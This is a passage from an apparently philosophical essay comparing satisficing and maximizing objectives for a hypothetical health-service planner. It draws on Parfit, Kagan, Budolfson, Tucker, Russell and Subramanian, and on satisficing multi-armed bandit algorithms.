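| The woman rises from 4 to 10 | No gain | Gain of 1 | Gain of 6 | +6 |
| The other 99 rise from 20 to 21 | No gain | No gain | No gain | +99 |
| The woman falls from 4 to 3 | No loss | No loss | Loss of 1 | −1 |

Only the shortfall planner has a reason to give the woman one more point. The headcount planner gains nothing from raising her unless she reaches 10, so it favors people who are already close. If four others were at 9, it would take all four of her points and give them one each, because that would bring four more people up to the floor and her loss wouldn't change the headcount.

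A shortfall planner gives a one-point gain the same weight whether it goes to someone at 4 or someone at 9. But if the planner squares the shortfalls before adding them, raising the woman from 4 to 5 reduces the sum by 36 − 25 = 11, while raising someone from 9 to 10 reduces it by 1.

Per-person floors are also separable when the planner adds up a value for each person. The woman's next point is worth the same whether the Egyptians were miserable or blissful, and whether her neighbours are at 20 or 200. If outcomes are uncertain, a small gain can matter even for someone whose forecast is above the floor. A person whose forecast is normally distributed with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 has about a 16% chance of falling below 10. Under a per-person cap, raising the mean to 13 with the same spread is worth about 0.11 of a point to the planner.

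A planner told to minimize total shortfall would record the woman's death as an improvement, because her shortfall of 6 would drop out of the total. Grill lists a similar objection to average utilitarianism, which implies that it is better if people with below-average welfare die at once. A safer instruction is to maximize the sum of min(welfare, 10) over everyone alive at the start, counting the dead as zero, so that her death would lower the total by 4.

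### One assigned task

Suppose the planner's only objective is to vaccinate 500 children in the district by June. Once it has done so, it has no reason to vaccinate the next child in the queue. It never had a reason to help the woman at 4, because the objective counts only vaccinated children.

These two omissions have different causes. The planner ignores the next child because of the aspiration, and removing the aspiration would fix that. But a planner that maximized vaccinations without limit would still ignore the woman, because it doesn't measure her welfare. It would also ignore harm to her. If the vaccination drive used up her nurse's time and her welfare fell from 4 to 3, the planner's measure of success would not change.

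The earlier choice between a total and a contribution can depend on how the task is worded. "See that 500 children are vaccinated" is complete if a charity has already done it, while "vaccinate 500 children" may send the planner looking for 500 more. Either way, the woman's next point motivates the planner only if a person notices her and assigns her case. This is reasonable where people review the district often, but it doesn't help her in the weeks when they don't.

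### What the floor costs

The shortfall floor is the only one of these designs that counts the woman's next point regardless of what her neighbours have, what the planner has already done, or whether anyone asks. But it can allow very large losses to other people. The planner counts no loss in bringing the other 99 people down from 20 to 10 if that raises her from 4 to 5, even though the total would fall by 989 points, from 1,984 to 995. Requiring the total to stay at 1,500 or above would limit the damage, but the planner could still give up 484 points.

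A better limit is the exchange rate that fixed the cap on the total. Each point above the floor counts as 0.01 of a point below it, so the planner will take at most 100 points from people above the floor to give the woman one. Raising all 99 of her neighbours from 20 to 21 would be worth 0.99, just less than her one point. This seems to me much closer to what most people would want from a health service. It also fits Casal's distinction, since reaching the floor has special importance but points above it still count.

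Even with the exchange rate, the planner can still favor long shots. A district of a hundred people limits how much good it can do below the floor, but if it served an unlimited population, a tiny chance of lifting enough people to 10 would outweigh certain help for the woman. As with the repaired cap, the planner also never has quite enough, so the designer would need another way to make it stop.

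## Many small gains, each passed over

So far the planner has faced one extra life-year at a time. A real planner would face such choices all year, so the number of life-years lost depends on how often it may pass one over.

Suppose the planner makes 1,000 small decisions over the year, such as whether to move a van or keep a clinic open an hour longer, and each secures either one life-year or none. The planner follows the fixed-distance version of comparative satisficing with a tolerance of one, so an option is good enough if it is at most one life-year worse than the best available. Securing nothing is therefore good enough in every decision. The planner can follow its rule all year and secure no life-years, falling short of its annual aspiration by all 1,000.

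Now apply the rule once, to the year's policy. The best policy yields 1,000 life-years, so the planner may choose only policies that yield 999 or 1,000. The result depends on how the designer groups the decisions:

| Grouping | Number of separate verdicts | Most the planner may forgo |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Batches of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Quarters of 250 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole year | 1 | 1 |

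A percentage rule avoids this problem if the percentage applies to what is at stake in each decision. When a decision could gain one life-year, gaining nothing falls short of 95%, so the planner must take each gain. If the planner applies the rule to batches of decisions instead, and every batch achieves at least 95% of its best possible gain, then the year's total is also at least 95% of its best, and the loss can't exceed 50 life-years.

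But the losses add up again if the planner accepts 95% of the forecast for the whole year. It starts with a forecast of 1,000 and gives up one life-year. The best it can achieve is now 999, so it compares 998 with 999, and then 997 with 998. The rule allows further losses until the forecast falls to 19, and by then the planner has given up 981 life-years.

An absolute aspiration prevents this, since with A at 1,000 life-years the planner would have to take every gain. But the same loss can occur in a better year. Suppose existing services already secure 1,000 life-years and the 1,000 decisions could add another 1,000. An acceptance rule lets the planner pass over all of these gains, even if it judges the year's policy as a whole, because 1,000 life-years already meets the aspiration.

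A capped planner would stop passing over gains slightly sooner, because each gain is worth more to it as its forecast falls. If the standard deviation is 20 and each gain requires giving up something the planner values at 0.01 of a life-year, it starts taking gains once the forecast drops to about 1,047. It still passes over roughly 950 of the 1,000.

### Copies of one planner

Suppose 500 regions each run a copy of the planner with an acceptance rule, and each region has that better year. Together, the copies could secure or forgo 500,000 surplus life-years.

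Human planners would probably settle these ties in different ways. One would change a van route because a nurse asked, and another would leave it alone. If an independent coin toss settled each tie, the regions would together secure about 250,000 of the surplus life-years, almost certainly to within 1,000 or so. Copies with the same tie-breaker would all settle ties the same way, so if it keeps the existing plan, all 500 regions lose everything above the aspiration level.

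The loss would also be hard to notice. Health officials often find a weak service by comparing it with its neighbours, but here every region would report the same 1,000 life-years, which is exactly the aspiration level.

*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, calls a related fault in moral theories an "each/we dilemma", in which each person acts rightly according to the theory but the group brings about something bad. It adds that the theory is at fault only if the people causing the harm are following it. A theory can sensibly excuse someone from a futile effort when everyone else is certain to do harm whatever that person does. This excuse doesn't apply to the copies, because all 500 are following their rule perfectly.

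### Parfit's thirsty men and harmless torturers

Philosophers have mostly studied small effects that add up across people. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert with painful thirst, and a thousand altruists with a pint of water each. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred altruists have poured, every man will get a tenth of a pint, and Parfit assumes nobody could notice another thousandth. But if the other 900 altruists keep their water for that reason, the men get a tenth of a pint each when they could have had a whole one.

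His companion case starts with a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Every day each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

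It would be absurd to conclude that the torturers have stopped doing wrong. Parfit therefore claims that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, an act that benefits nobody can be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

The torturers' old method resembles the planner's year, because a single agent performs all thousand acts and we can ask what they add up to. The new method is more like the 500 copies, where no agent is responsible for the whole loss.

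In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdraws his earlier appeal to what a group does and relies on the effects of single acts. One reason is that it is hard to say who belongs to the group without first picking out the people whose own acts have some real effect, however slight. He also imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a day when the machines are already half primed. Whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed them, the nephew does the same thing to the victims, and Parfit thinks the objection to his act is the same.

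On this later view, pouring a pint into the cart is as good as carrying it to one man, because a thousandth of a pint for each of a thousand men gives the same total relief. A linear maximizer would count the benefits this way, but this requires that pain can lessen by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

### Kagan's expected-value reply

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds unnoticeable changes in pain hard to believe in, and tries to condemn the torturers without them. He starts with purchases of factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases change nothing, but a purchase has a 1-in-25 chance of adding a crate, so the expected effect is

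1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

The day's total determines whether a given purchase matters. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so none of the 67 purchases makes a difference. If customers buy 150, he orders six crates, and any one of the buyers could have reduced that to five by staying away. A shopper who can't predict the total has a 1-in-25 chance of being part of one that is a multiple of 25. Kagan accepts that if the shopper knew that exactly 66 others would buy, her own purchase would do no harm.

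He then argues that the torture case works the same way. Suppose a machine has a thousand switches, and we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. The victim answers no when every switch is off and yes when every switch is on. If no setting felt different from the one before it, his answer would never change. So at least one switch changes how he feels, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

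In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky objected that "in pain" is vague. It has no sharp boundary, so a victim who goes through the settings in order has to change his answer somewhere, but the change needn't reflect a change in what he feels. Kagan had anticipated something like this objection, and he answers that the victim is spontaneously reporting his experience, so a different report is evidence of a different experience.

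Later writers disagree about this exchange. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach to the pints of water untenable. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the expected-value approach without relying on the victim's reports. Either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected result is much the same. This seems right as long as the differences add up, since a thousand differences of zero can't add up to a severe pain. Still insisting that no switch makes the pain worse has a serious drawback, which Parfit points out. It requires giving up the principle that if each pain in a series is at least as bad as the next, the first is at least as bad as the last.

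Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the arithmetic instead. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows all this knows that a trigger exists, but also that her purchase almost certainly won't set it off.

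Her purchase would need a 1-in-5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts to add one expected shirt. Suppose Richard's sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that the other customers buy exactly 18,000 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion, so her purchase adds about 0.00000006 of a shirt on average.

The T-shirt case shows that the expected effect of one act can be far below the average effect of many such acts. How often real supply chains resemble Richard's business is an empirical question. Alastair Norcross, who made an argument similar to Kagan's about chickens, maintains that the attacks on it fail. Nefsky is also doubtful about expected value. In her survey of the subject, as reported in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she notes that an individual has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance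 of making only a very tiny one. A linear maximizer has no reason to ignore the act in either case.

### Making no difference and having no motive

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, summarizes the argument that all these philosophers are discussing. One act makes no difference to the outcome, so the outcome gives nobody a reason to do it or refrain from it. A satisfied planner may look as if it is reasoning in the same way, but it isn't. For a small gain,

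motive ≈ (value of one more life-year to the agent) × (expected life-years the act adds).

Kagan, Nefsky and Budolfson disagree about how many life-years, chickens or units of pain an act can be expected to add. A satisficer that has reached its aspiration level can agree with Kagan about that number and still have no motive to act, because it gives the extra life-year no value.

Suppose a hospital opens an extra clinic session, worth 25 life-years, for every 25 referrals it receives. By Kagan's reasoning, one more referral is worth one expected life-year. Here is how it looks to different agents:

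| Agent | Expected life-years from one referral | Motive to refer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maximizer that doesn't know the total | 1 | 1 |
| Linear maximizer that knows there are 66 other referrals | 0 | 0 |
| Capped planner with a forecast of 1,100 | 1 | Less than a millionth |
| Planner whose current plan passes its acceptance rule | 1 | 0 |

Neither the linear maximizer nor the planner with the acceptance rule has a motive to act, but new information would affect them differently. If the maximizer learned that there were really 74 other referrals, it would make the 75th at once, because that would open another session. The planner could learn the same thing and still have no reason to act.

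So Kagan's reply, if it works, gives a linear maximizer enough reason to act. But it can't motivate a satisfied planner, because proving that an act helps someone doesn't change how much the planner values that help.

In Parfit's variant of the water case, the cart holds a thousand pints and is already full. If a latecomer adds his pint, a pint overflows and runs down a drain, so he has no reason to pour even though the men are still thirsty. A planner that has reached its aspiration level acts as if the cart were full, even though the extra water would reach the men.

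The arithmetic in Budolfson's T-shirt case is nearly identical to that of a planner with step utility. In both cases the act counts only if it lands on a narrow trigger, and the chance of that can be tiny. But Richard's trigger determines whether more shirts exist, while the planner's determines only whether it counts a life-year that somebody will live in any case.

Parfit's original claim about sets of acts helps with some satisficers. If a planner with a tolerance of one life-year considers its thousand omissions together, they lose 1,000 life-years, which exceeds the tolerance. The claim does not help with a planner that has an acceptance rule and an aspiration of 1,000, because the same omissions reduce the year's total from 2,000 life-years to 1,000, which is still enough.

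### Judging whole policies

The obvious way to keep small losses from adding up is to judge the year's policy as a whole instead of each decision. Under the fixed-distance rule, this cuts the greatest possible loss from 1,000 life-years to one.

However, the rule gives no reason to judge a planner by a single year in one region. A planner that is allowed to lose one life-year annually can lose ten in a decade, and 500 copies can lose 5,000. Judging all the copies together over the whole decade would bring the limit back down to one life-year, but the designer would have to know in advance how long the system will run and how many copies there will be.

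Judging the policy as a whole also doesn't show which decision was wrong. If the planner passes over two life-years, one for each of two patients, the year's policy fails, but either omission would have been acceptable without the other. If either patient complained, the planner could answer that it was entitled to one omission.

The difficulty is greater when the goal is vague. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, argues that nearly all our ends are vague and that we pursue them through long series of actions. Someone who wants to run a marathon usually hasn't settled on a particular race or finishing time. If she skips a training session, there is seldom a fact about whether skipping that session kept her from running a marathon, though she will certainly fail if she skips them all. "Provide a good health service" is a goal of this kind. Setting a numerical target for the year makes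 it definite whether the goal was met, but the number may be more precise than anything the designer had in mind.

### Keeping a running account

The planner could instead keep a running total of the life-years it passes over, up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 50 life-years per year, it would take every gain it finds once that year's total reaches 50. This lets us judge each decision as it arises, rather than only judging the policy afterwards.

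The account must include fractions and small chances. If the planner rounds to the nearest whole life-year, it records each of a thousand losses of 0.4 as zero, although they add up to 400 life-years. Parfit makes the same point about nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each of a reactor's many components has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. With a thousand such components, one would expect a catastrophe about every thousand days.

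A planner that has stopped looking for improvements will have none to record, so it can miss hundreds of better van routes and still end the year with a recorded total of zero. To prevent this, the designer would have to require it to keep searching or have someone else check what it missed.

The limit is also arbitrary from the patients' point of view. If the planner uses up its allowance early in the year, the fiftieth person loses a life-year, while the fifty-first gets one despite having no greater need. When the allowance resets in January, another fifty people can each lose a life-year.

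Recording the total secured instead of the losses doesn't solve the problem. If a planner with an acceptance rule reaches 1,000 life-years by September, it can ignore every small gain until the new year. A target-aiming planner, which already carries its aspiration forward from step to step, would actively avoid those gains.

### Sharing one aspiration among agents

The 500 copies could share an aspiration of 500,000 life-years instead of having 1,000 each. If one region fell short, planners elsewhere would then have a motive to send it their idle vans. They have no such motive when each planner's aspiration covers only its own share. But once the joint total reaches 500,000, all 500 copies lose their motive to do more, including the copy in a region that has had a terrible year.

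The designer also has to decide how the joint aspiration guides each copy. Dividing the credit for joint work gives the wrong answer in one of Parfit's examples. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. It takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift, and four are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If five rescuers share the credit for a hundred lives, each gets 20, so joining looks better than saving ten. But the miners will survive without the fifth person, and the ten will die if that person joins the four. Copies that counted their shares this way would join projects that already had enough help.

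Kagan rejects assigning each person a share of a group's results, both for this reason and because such a share has no particular connection to what the person's own act changed. He is also unsure how a group's duty would pass to its members, or what a member should do when that duty conflicts with her own duties.

Even if the designer stops assigning shares of the joint total and has each copy consider what its own act adds to it, two copies can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose two neighbouring regions use an old vaccination schedule and together secure 1,000 life-years. If both switched to a new schedule, they would secure 1,100, but if only one switched, the mismatch would cut the total to 900. As long as each agent expects the other to keep the old schedule, neither can expect to raise the total by switching. Parfit's 1988 draft discusses cases with this structure, taken from the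 philosopher Donald Regan.

Parfit thinks that two agents who both want the best outcome will usually coordinate without communicating. Because that outcome stands out, each can predict that the other will aim for it, so both switch. That prediction is reasonable only if the other agent wants the best outcome. If the two copies share an aspiration of 1,000, the old schedule already satisfies both, so each should expect the other to keep it. Communicating wouldn't help either, because neither has a motive to propose the switch.

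## Stopping because it is enough and stopping because more costs too much

A planner that passes up an extra life-year may still be trying to maximize life-years. Checking another van route takes computing time, and somebody has to drive the route before anyone can rely on it. If the check takes more time and work than the route's likely benefit justifies, even a maximizing planner will skip it, which looks the same as satisficing from the outside.

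Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, uses two characters to distinguish these motives. Mary, whom he calls a motivated submaximizer, wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because getting more would mean giving up something else she cares about. Suzy, whom he calls a satisficer, doesn't care about getting as much as she can, and takes less because less already gives her what she wants.

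His definitions assume that the agent knows all its options and how they rank, so ignorance can't explain why it picks a lesser one. A motivated submaximizer aims at as much of a good as possible but picks a lesser option because of a countervailing consideration. A satisficer aims at some level short of the most it could get and picks a lesser option because that option reaches the level. It must also want the level purely for its own sake. Someone who habitually aims at "enough" because she has learned that this habit does the most good overall is not a satisficer in this sense, since her underlying aim is to maximize.

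A countervailing consideration must count against the better option and rest on something other than what makes both options good. Suppose one plan secures 1,000 life-years, and a second secures those plus one more but burns extra fuel. The extra fuel is a reason against the second plan, but the 1,000 life-years are not, because the second plan secures them too. Tucker's examples of countervailing considerations include loyalty to one's family and rules against violating people's rights, and cost also fits the definition.

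### The house-seller

The philosopher Michael Slote gives the example of a man who accepts a good enough offer for his house without holding out for the highest price. Philosophers sometimes cite the case in support of satisficing, but the man may accept either because he doesn't want more money or because he is tired of showing the house to strangers. Tucker concludes that the case supports only the weaker claim that at least one of these two kinds of choice can be appropriate.

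In Slote's account, such people are more like Mary than Suzy. He holds that a moderate person always has a reason to take the better option, and takes it when other things are equal, but that not needing more can count against taking it. This explanation is hard to apply to the health planner, because the seller doesn't need the extra money, whereas the person who would get the extra life-year presumably needs it.

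Slote also quotes Simon's remark that a firm takes the best of the options it knows. Like the seller in Simon's 1955 paper, such a firm uses its aspiration level to decide when to stop looking, not to choose among the offers it already has.

### Where a costly search stops

Suppose the seller receives offers one at a time. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and waiting for the next one costs c. If his best offer so far is x, another offer helps only if it comes in above x, so its expected benefit is

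∫ (u − x) du, from x to 1, = (1 − x)² / 2.

He should wait as long as this exceeds c. The stopping level r is where the two are equal:

(1 − r)² / 2 = c, so r = 1 − √(2c).

He needs to look only one offer ahead. His best offer never gets worse, so if another isn't worth waiting for now, it won't be worth waiting for later. At c = 0.02 he stops at 0.8, and at c = 0.0002 he stops at 0.98. A seller with a fixed aspiration of 0.8 stops at 0.8 in both cases.

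Suppose a health plan can be worth anything from 0 to 1,250 life-years, and checking one uses staff time that would otherwise secure 25 life-years. Then c is 25/1,250, or 0.02, and the cost-based planner stops at the first plan worth at least 0.8 × 1,250 = 1,000 life-years. A planner with an aspiration of 1,000 stops at the same plan. Each checks five plans on average and ends up with one worth about 1,125 life-years, or 1,000 after subtracting the 125 lost to checking.

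The match disappears at any other price:

| Cost of checking one plan | Cost-based planner stops at | Its average result after costs | Average result after costs with an aspiration of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 life-years | 384 | 384 | −375 |
| 25 life-years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 life-years | 1,225 | 1,225 | 1,124 |

An aspiration limits a satisficer's effort only when it is easy to reach. In the first row, where checking a plan uses up many life-years, the planner with the aspiration searches far too much, contrary to the common picture of a satisficer as an agent that takes things easy. It keeps searching until it finds a plan worth at least 1,000, and on average it uses up 1,500 life-years to get a plan worth 1,125.

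Whether the cost-based planner submaximizes depends on what its objective counts. Tucker points out that waiting for more offers is an option the seller can rank with the others. If checking further loses life-years and the planner counts them, stopping is its best option, and the planner is a linear maximizer that includes its own search in W. If checking uses money or electricity, which W leaves out, the planner gives up some welfare for something else and is a motivated submaximizer.

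### Three tests

Offering the planners the nurse's free improvement to the van route is one way to tell them apart. A planner that stopped because of cost has no reason left to refuse it, while a planner with an acceptance rule may accept or refuse it. The improvement is free only if it sacrifices nothing the planner cares about. If the route saves time because the driver vaccinates children without asking their parents, a planner that respects consent will refuse it however much it wants the life-year.

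A tester could instead cut the cost of computation to a hundredth and watch where the planner stops. The cost-based planner's stopping point moves from 1,000 to 1,225, while a planner with a fixed aspiration stops at the same point as before.

For the last test, suppose each plan serves ten identical regions, so it yields ten times as much but still costs 25 life-years to check. Relative to the stakes, c falls to 0.002, and the cost-based planner keeps searching until it finds a plan at least about 94% as good as the best possible one, up from 80%. The planner with a fixed target of 1,000 life-years in total accepts any plan at least 8% as good as the best possible one, so it will usually take the first plan it sees.

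| Agent | Free improvement from 1,000 to 1,001 | Checking costs a hundredth as much | Every plan yields ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based stopping | Takes it | Stops at 1,225 | Holds out for 94% of the best plan |
| Acceptance rule with A at 1,000 | May take or leave it | Stops at 1,000 | Settles for 8% of the best plan |
| Simon's firm with A at 1,000 | Takes it | Stops at 1,000 | Settles for 8% of the best plan |
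| Target-aiming agent with A at 1,000 | Avoids or offsets it | Aims at 1,000 | Aims at 8% of the best plan |

For cost-based stopping, cheaper computation and higher stakes come to the same thing, because only the ratio between them enters the formula. They come apart for a satisficer, and raising the stakes is the more revealing test because it can make a satisficer search less. (A designer could hide this by raising the aspiration tenfold as well, and then the planner would stop at 80% again.)

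Cost-based restraint therefore shrinks as computing gets cheaper. The cost-based planner's stopping level falls short of the best possible plan by √(2c) of the range, which is 250 life-years at the original price. If the price of checking a plan halved every year, the gap would be 125 life-years after two years and about 8 after ten. The planner's goal would be the same throughout, so a designer who valued its restraint would have been relying on the price of computing.

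Other costs can slow this down. If 5 of the 25 life-years go to a trial drive that no computer can shorten, then free computation raises the stopping level only to about 1,138. This kind of restraint lasts only as long as the costs behind it, and an AI system that gets better at simulating trial drives will reduce those too.

### The best program for a limited machine

Computer scientists have a theory of stopping when further deliberation isn't worth the time and computation it takes, and this theory needs no aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* starts from the premise that perfect rationality is impossible because choosing takes time. A chess program that worked out the rational move before playing might take 10^50 times too long. The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed maximizing expected utility while taking into account the resources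 used in deliberation, and Simon himself wrote in 1976 of finding the best decision "net of computational costs".

The difficulty with this proposal is that working out how long to think also takes thinking. The seller's formula looks effortless only because it assumes that he knows the range of offers and how likely each one is. Russell and Subramanian therefore move the optimization from the machine to its designer. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its hardware can run:

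best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here V is the expected utility of what the program does in the environments E, including the effect of its delays. One of their theorems assumes that each unit of time lowers utility by a fixed amount c. If the machine has several decision procedures, and procedure i gives quality qᵢ after running for time tᵢ, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest qᵢ − c × tᵢ.

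Suppose the health planner has a rough method that yields 900 life-years after an hour, a standard one that yields 1,000 after five hours, and a thorough one that yields 1,100 after fifty. If each hour of planning loses 10 life-years, the standard method is best, with a net 950 against 890 for the rough method and 600 for the thorough one. If each hour loses only one, the thorough method is best, with a net 1,050. In the first case the planner may look content with 1,000 life-years, but its calculation doesn't use 1,000 as a target.

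The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which applies the same idea to people. Researchers work out which mental strategy would make the best use of a person's limited time and computing power, then compare it with what people do. Someone with a job and limited free evenings who rents the first decent flat may be following an excellent strategy. This explains why she stops without assuming that she is indifferent to a better flat, so it is also a case of stopping because more costs too much.

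The best program for a machine may contain an aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers could calculate the optimal level for certain problems. A designer who calculates it on the assumption that each check uses up 25 life-years can write "stop at 1,000" into the planner and leave out the calculation. Tucker's distinction then applies differently to the designer, who wants as many life-years as possible after subtracting those used by checks, and the planner, which is only set to reach 1,000. If checks come to use up far fewer life-years, the designer has a reason to raise the number, but the planner will still stop at 1,000. If nobody updates the number, the region loses about 100 life-years a year.

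A person can drop the habit of aiming at enough when it no longer serves her, but the planner can't, because its designer gave it only the aspiration level and not the larger aim behind it.

### Learning agents whose goal is the aspiration

In another line of research, the aspiration is part of the agent's goal from the start. Most of this work uses multi-armed bandits, a standard learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The health planner, for example, might choose among several reminder letters to parents, where a success is a vaccinated child. The usual measure of failure is regret, the expected number of successes lost by not sending the best letter every time. Without prior knowledge, even the best algorithms' regret keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of trials.

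Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. It gives each arm the value

n × (E − R),

where n is how often the agent has tried the arm, E is the arm's average payoff so far, and R is the aspiration. The agent always picks the arm with the highest value.

Suppose letter one has worked 40% of the time in seven trials and letter two 60% of the time in two. If R is 0.7, neither is good enough and their values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent sends letter two, which it knows less about. If R is 0.3, both are good enough and their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent sends letter one, although letter two has the higher success rate. The agent explores until it is satisfied and then stays with what it knows. If 40% and 60% are the true rates, sending another thousand copies of letter one instead of letter two means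 200 fewer vaccinations.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually settles on an arm with a payoff above R if there is one. They also argue that its regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs, if R is halfway between the payoffs of the best and second-best arms. With two arms that succeed 51% and 49% of the time, the limit is about 50 lost successes by their formula. They say the approximations in their derivation could make the limit inaccurate, but regret stayed below it in simulations. In a test with 100 arms, averaged over 1,000 simulations, the rule found the best arm faster than the standard algorithms.

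This finite-regret result is impressive, but it shows how a well-placed target can help a maximizer and has little to do with being content with enough. When R lies between the top two arms, only the best arm is good enough, so satisficing and maximizing coincide. The agent also needs a fact about the payoffs that it normally wouldn't have, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call this a type of "cheating".

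A study with a different yardstick comes closer to satisficing in Tucker's sense. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, replace ordinary regret with the total shortfall below a satisfaction level S:

S-regret = sum over all trials of max(S − expected payoff, 0).

They say there is "no benefit in overfulfilling" S. The formula is another form of capped utility that caps each arm's average payoff.

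Their algorithm, Sat-UCB, chooses as follows:

1. If some arm's average so far is at least S, it picks one of those arms.
2. If none is, but some arms could still plausibly reach S given how little the agent has tried them, it picks one of those at random.
3. Otherwise it uses UCB1, a standard maximizing algorithm that favours arms with a high average or few trials.

If at least one arm pays more than S, the S-regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of trials. If no arm reaches S, the algorithm's ordinary regret grows logarithmically, as UCB1's does. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard's *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) had already found that regret can stay bounded when the agent only has to be sufficiently confident that an arm is good enough. Michel and colleagues dispute a lower bound from that line of work, which says that the shortfall must keep growing,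 because its proof assumed that the agent has to find every satisfactory arm, although finding one is enough.

In one experiment they used twenty arms with average payoffs of 0, 0.05 and so on up to 0.95, and set S at 0.8, which four arms reach. Over 100 runs, Sat-UCB's S-regret levelled off while UCB1's kept rising, because UCB1 kept trying arms below S in its search for the best one. With S at 1, which no arm reaches, Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1. A constant limit on S-regret can still be large. For the twenty arms, the formula in their theorem gives about 2,260, about what an agent would lose by choosing the worst arm 2,800 times, although the algorithm did much better in practice.

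The guarantee holds however Sat-UCB picks among the satisfactory arms. If it picked the one with the best average, it would capture most of the gains above S that it learned about. The version that worked best in the experiments picks the arm whose plausible range lies mostly above S, so it favours an arm with a fairly certain average of 0.85 over one with an uncertain average of 0.95. S-regret is the same for a planner that accepts the nurse's free improvement and one that ignores it.

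Michel and colleagues say that computation is not an issue in bandit problems, so saving it can't be the reason for satisficing there. Their reason still depends on a downside to searching further, which is the risk of trying arms that turn out badly. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* extends the work to tasks with many connected steps and gives a reason that doesn't depend on any such downside: many tasks have plenty of good solutions and no best one that stands out. This is true of driving to work but less true of a health service, where the better of two plans can save people who would die under the other.

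### Is satisficing more than cheap optimization?

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* states that satisficing is "not merely a cheaper approximation to optimization". Its evidence comes from foraging animals, which tend to prefer a variable food source when they expect to find less than they need and a reliable one when they expect to find enough. In risk-sensitive satisficing, too, attitude to risk depends on whether the goal has been reached.

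The paper's contribution is to rewrite that rule as an estimate of each arm's payoff:

estimate = (1 − ρ) × S + ρ × (average payoff so far),

where ρ is the arm's share of all trials. An arm that the agent has hardly tried gets an estimate close to the aspiration. In one simulation, two arms paid off 20% and 80% of the time, and S was 0.6. The agent alternated between them for 100 steps and then chose freely. It abandoned the worse arm, and its estimate for that arm drifted from the observed rate back up to 0.6, although it had kept all its data. The goal therefore shapes what the agent expects, which a mere stopping rule would not do.

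The performance tests are weaker support for the claim. They used eight arms with random success rates, over 1,000 simulations. With S halfway between the top two arms, the rule had lower regret than a variant of Sat-UCB. With S at 1, its regret grew linearly, and a version that lowered S in response to evidence did better. All these results measure loss against the best arm, which is a maximizer's standard, so a good score shows that an aspiration can be a good shortcut to the optimum.

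The foraging evidence doesn't quite settle the matter either. An animal that will starve unless it finds a certain amount of food by nightfall has something like a step utility, and a maximizer with step utility also gambles when it expects to fall short and plays safe when it expects to succeed. The paper is right that saving computation doesn't explain the switch between gambling and playing safe, but an ordinary maximizer with a threshold in its utility would explain it equally well.

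### When behaviour doesn't show which kind it is

Many real designs are built for both reasons. Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021), in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, say that satisficing and optimizing algorithms have "essentially different aims". Yet they recommend their satisficing algorithm because it needs less exploration and running time, which are reasons a maximizer would give. They compare it to a student who studies more efficiently once she knows the pass mark. She may want only to pass the exam, or she may stop at the pass mark to free her evenings for something else.

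Some satisficing algorithms contain a maximizer. The method in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) runs an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm to find a candidate arm, then tries that arm repeatedly to test whether it is good enough. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) uses similar steps for problems in which each trial also uses up limited resources. Such an agent may stop because an arm has passed the test or because the resources have run out, and an observer who sees only that it stopped can't tell which.

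The three tests can also give misleading results. Suppose a planner maximizes life-years, but each route change loses two because drivers get lost in the first week. The planner turns down the nurse's route, which is worth one life-year, and so looks indifferent to the gain. A larger offer distinguishes it from a planner with an acceptance rule, which may turn down even 300 life-years, because this planner accepts any change worth more than two.

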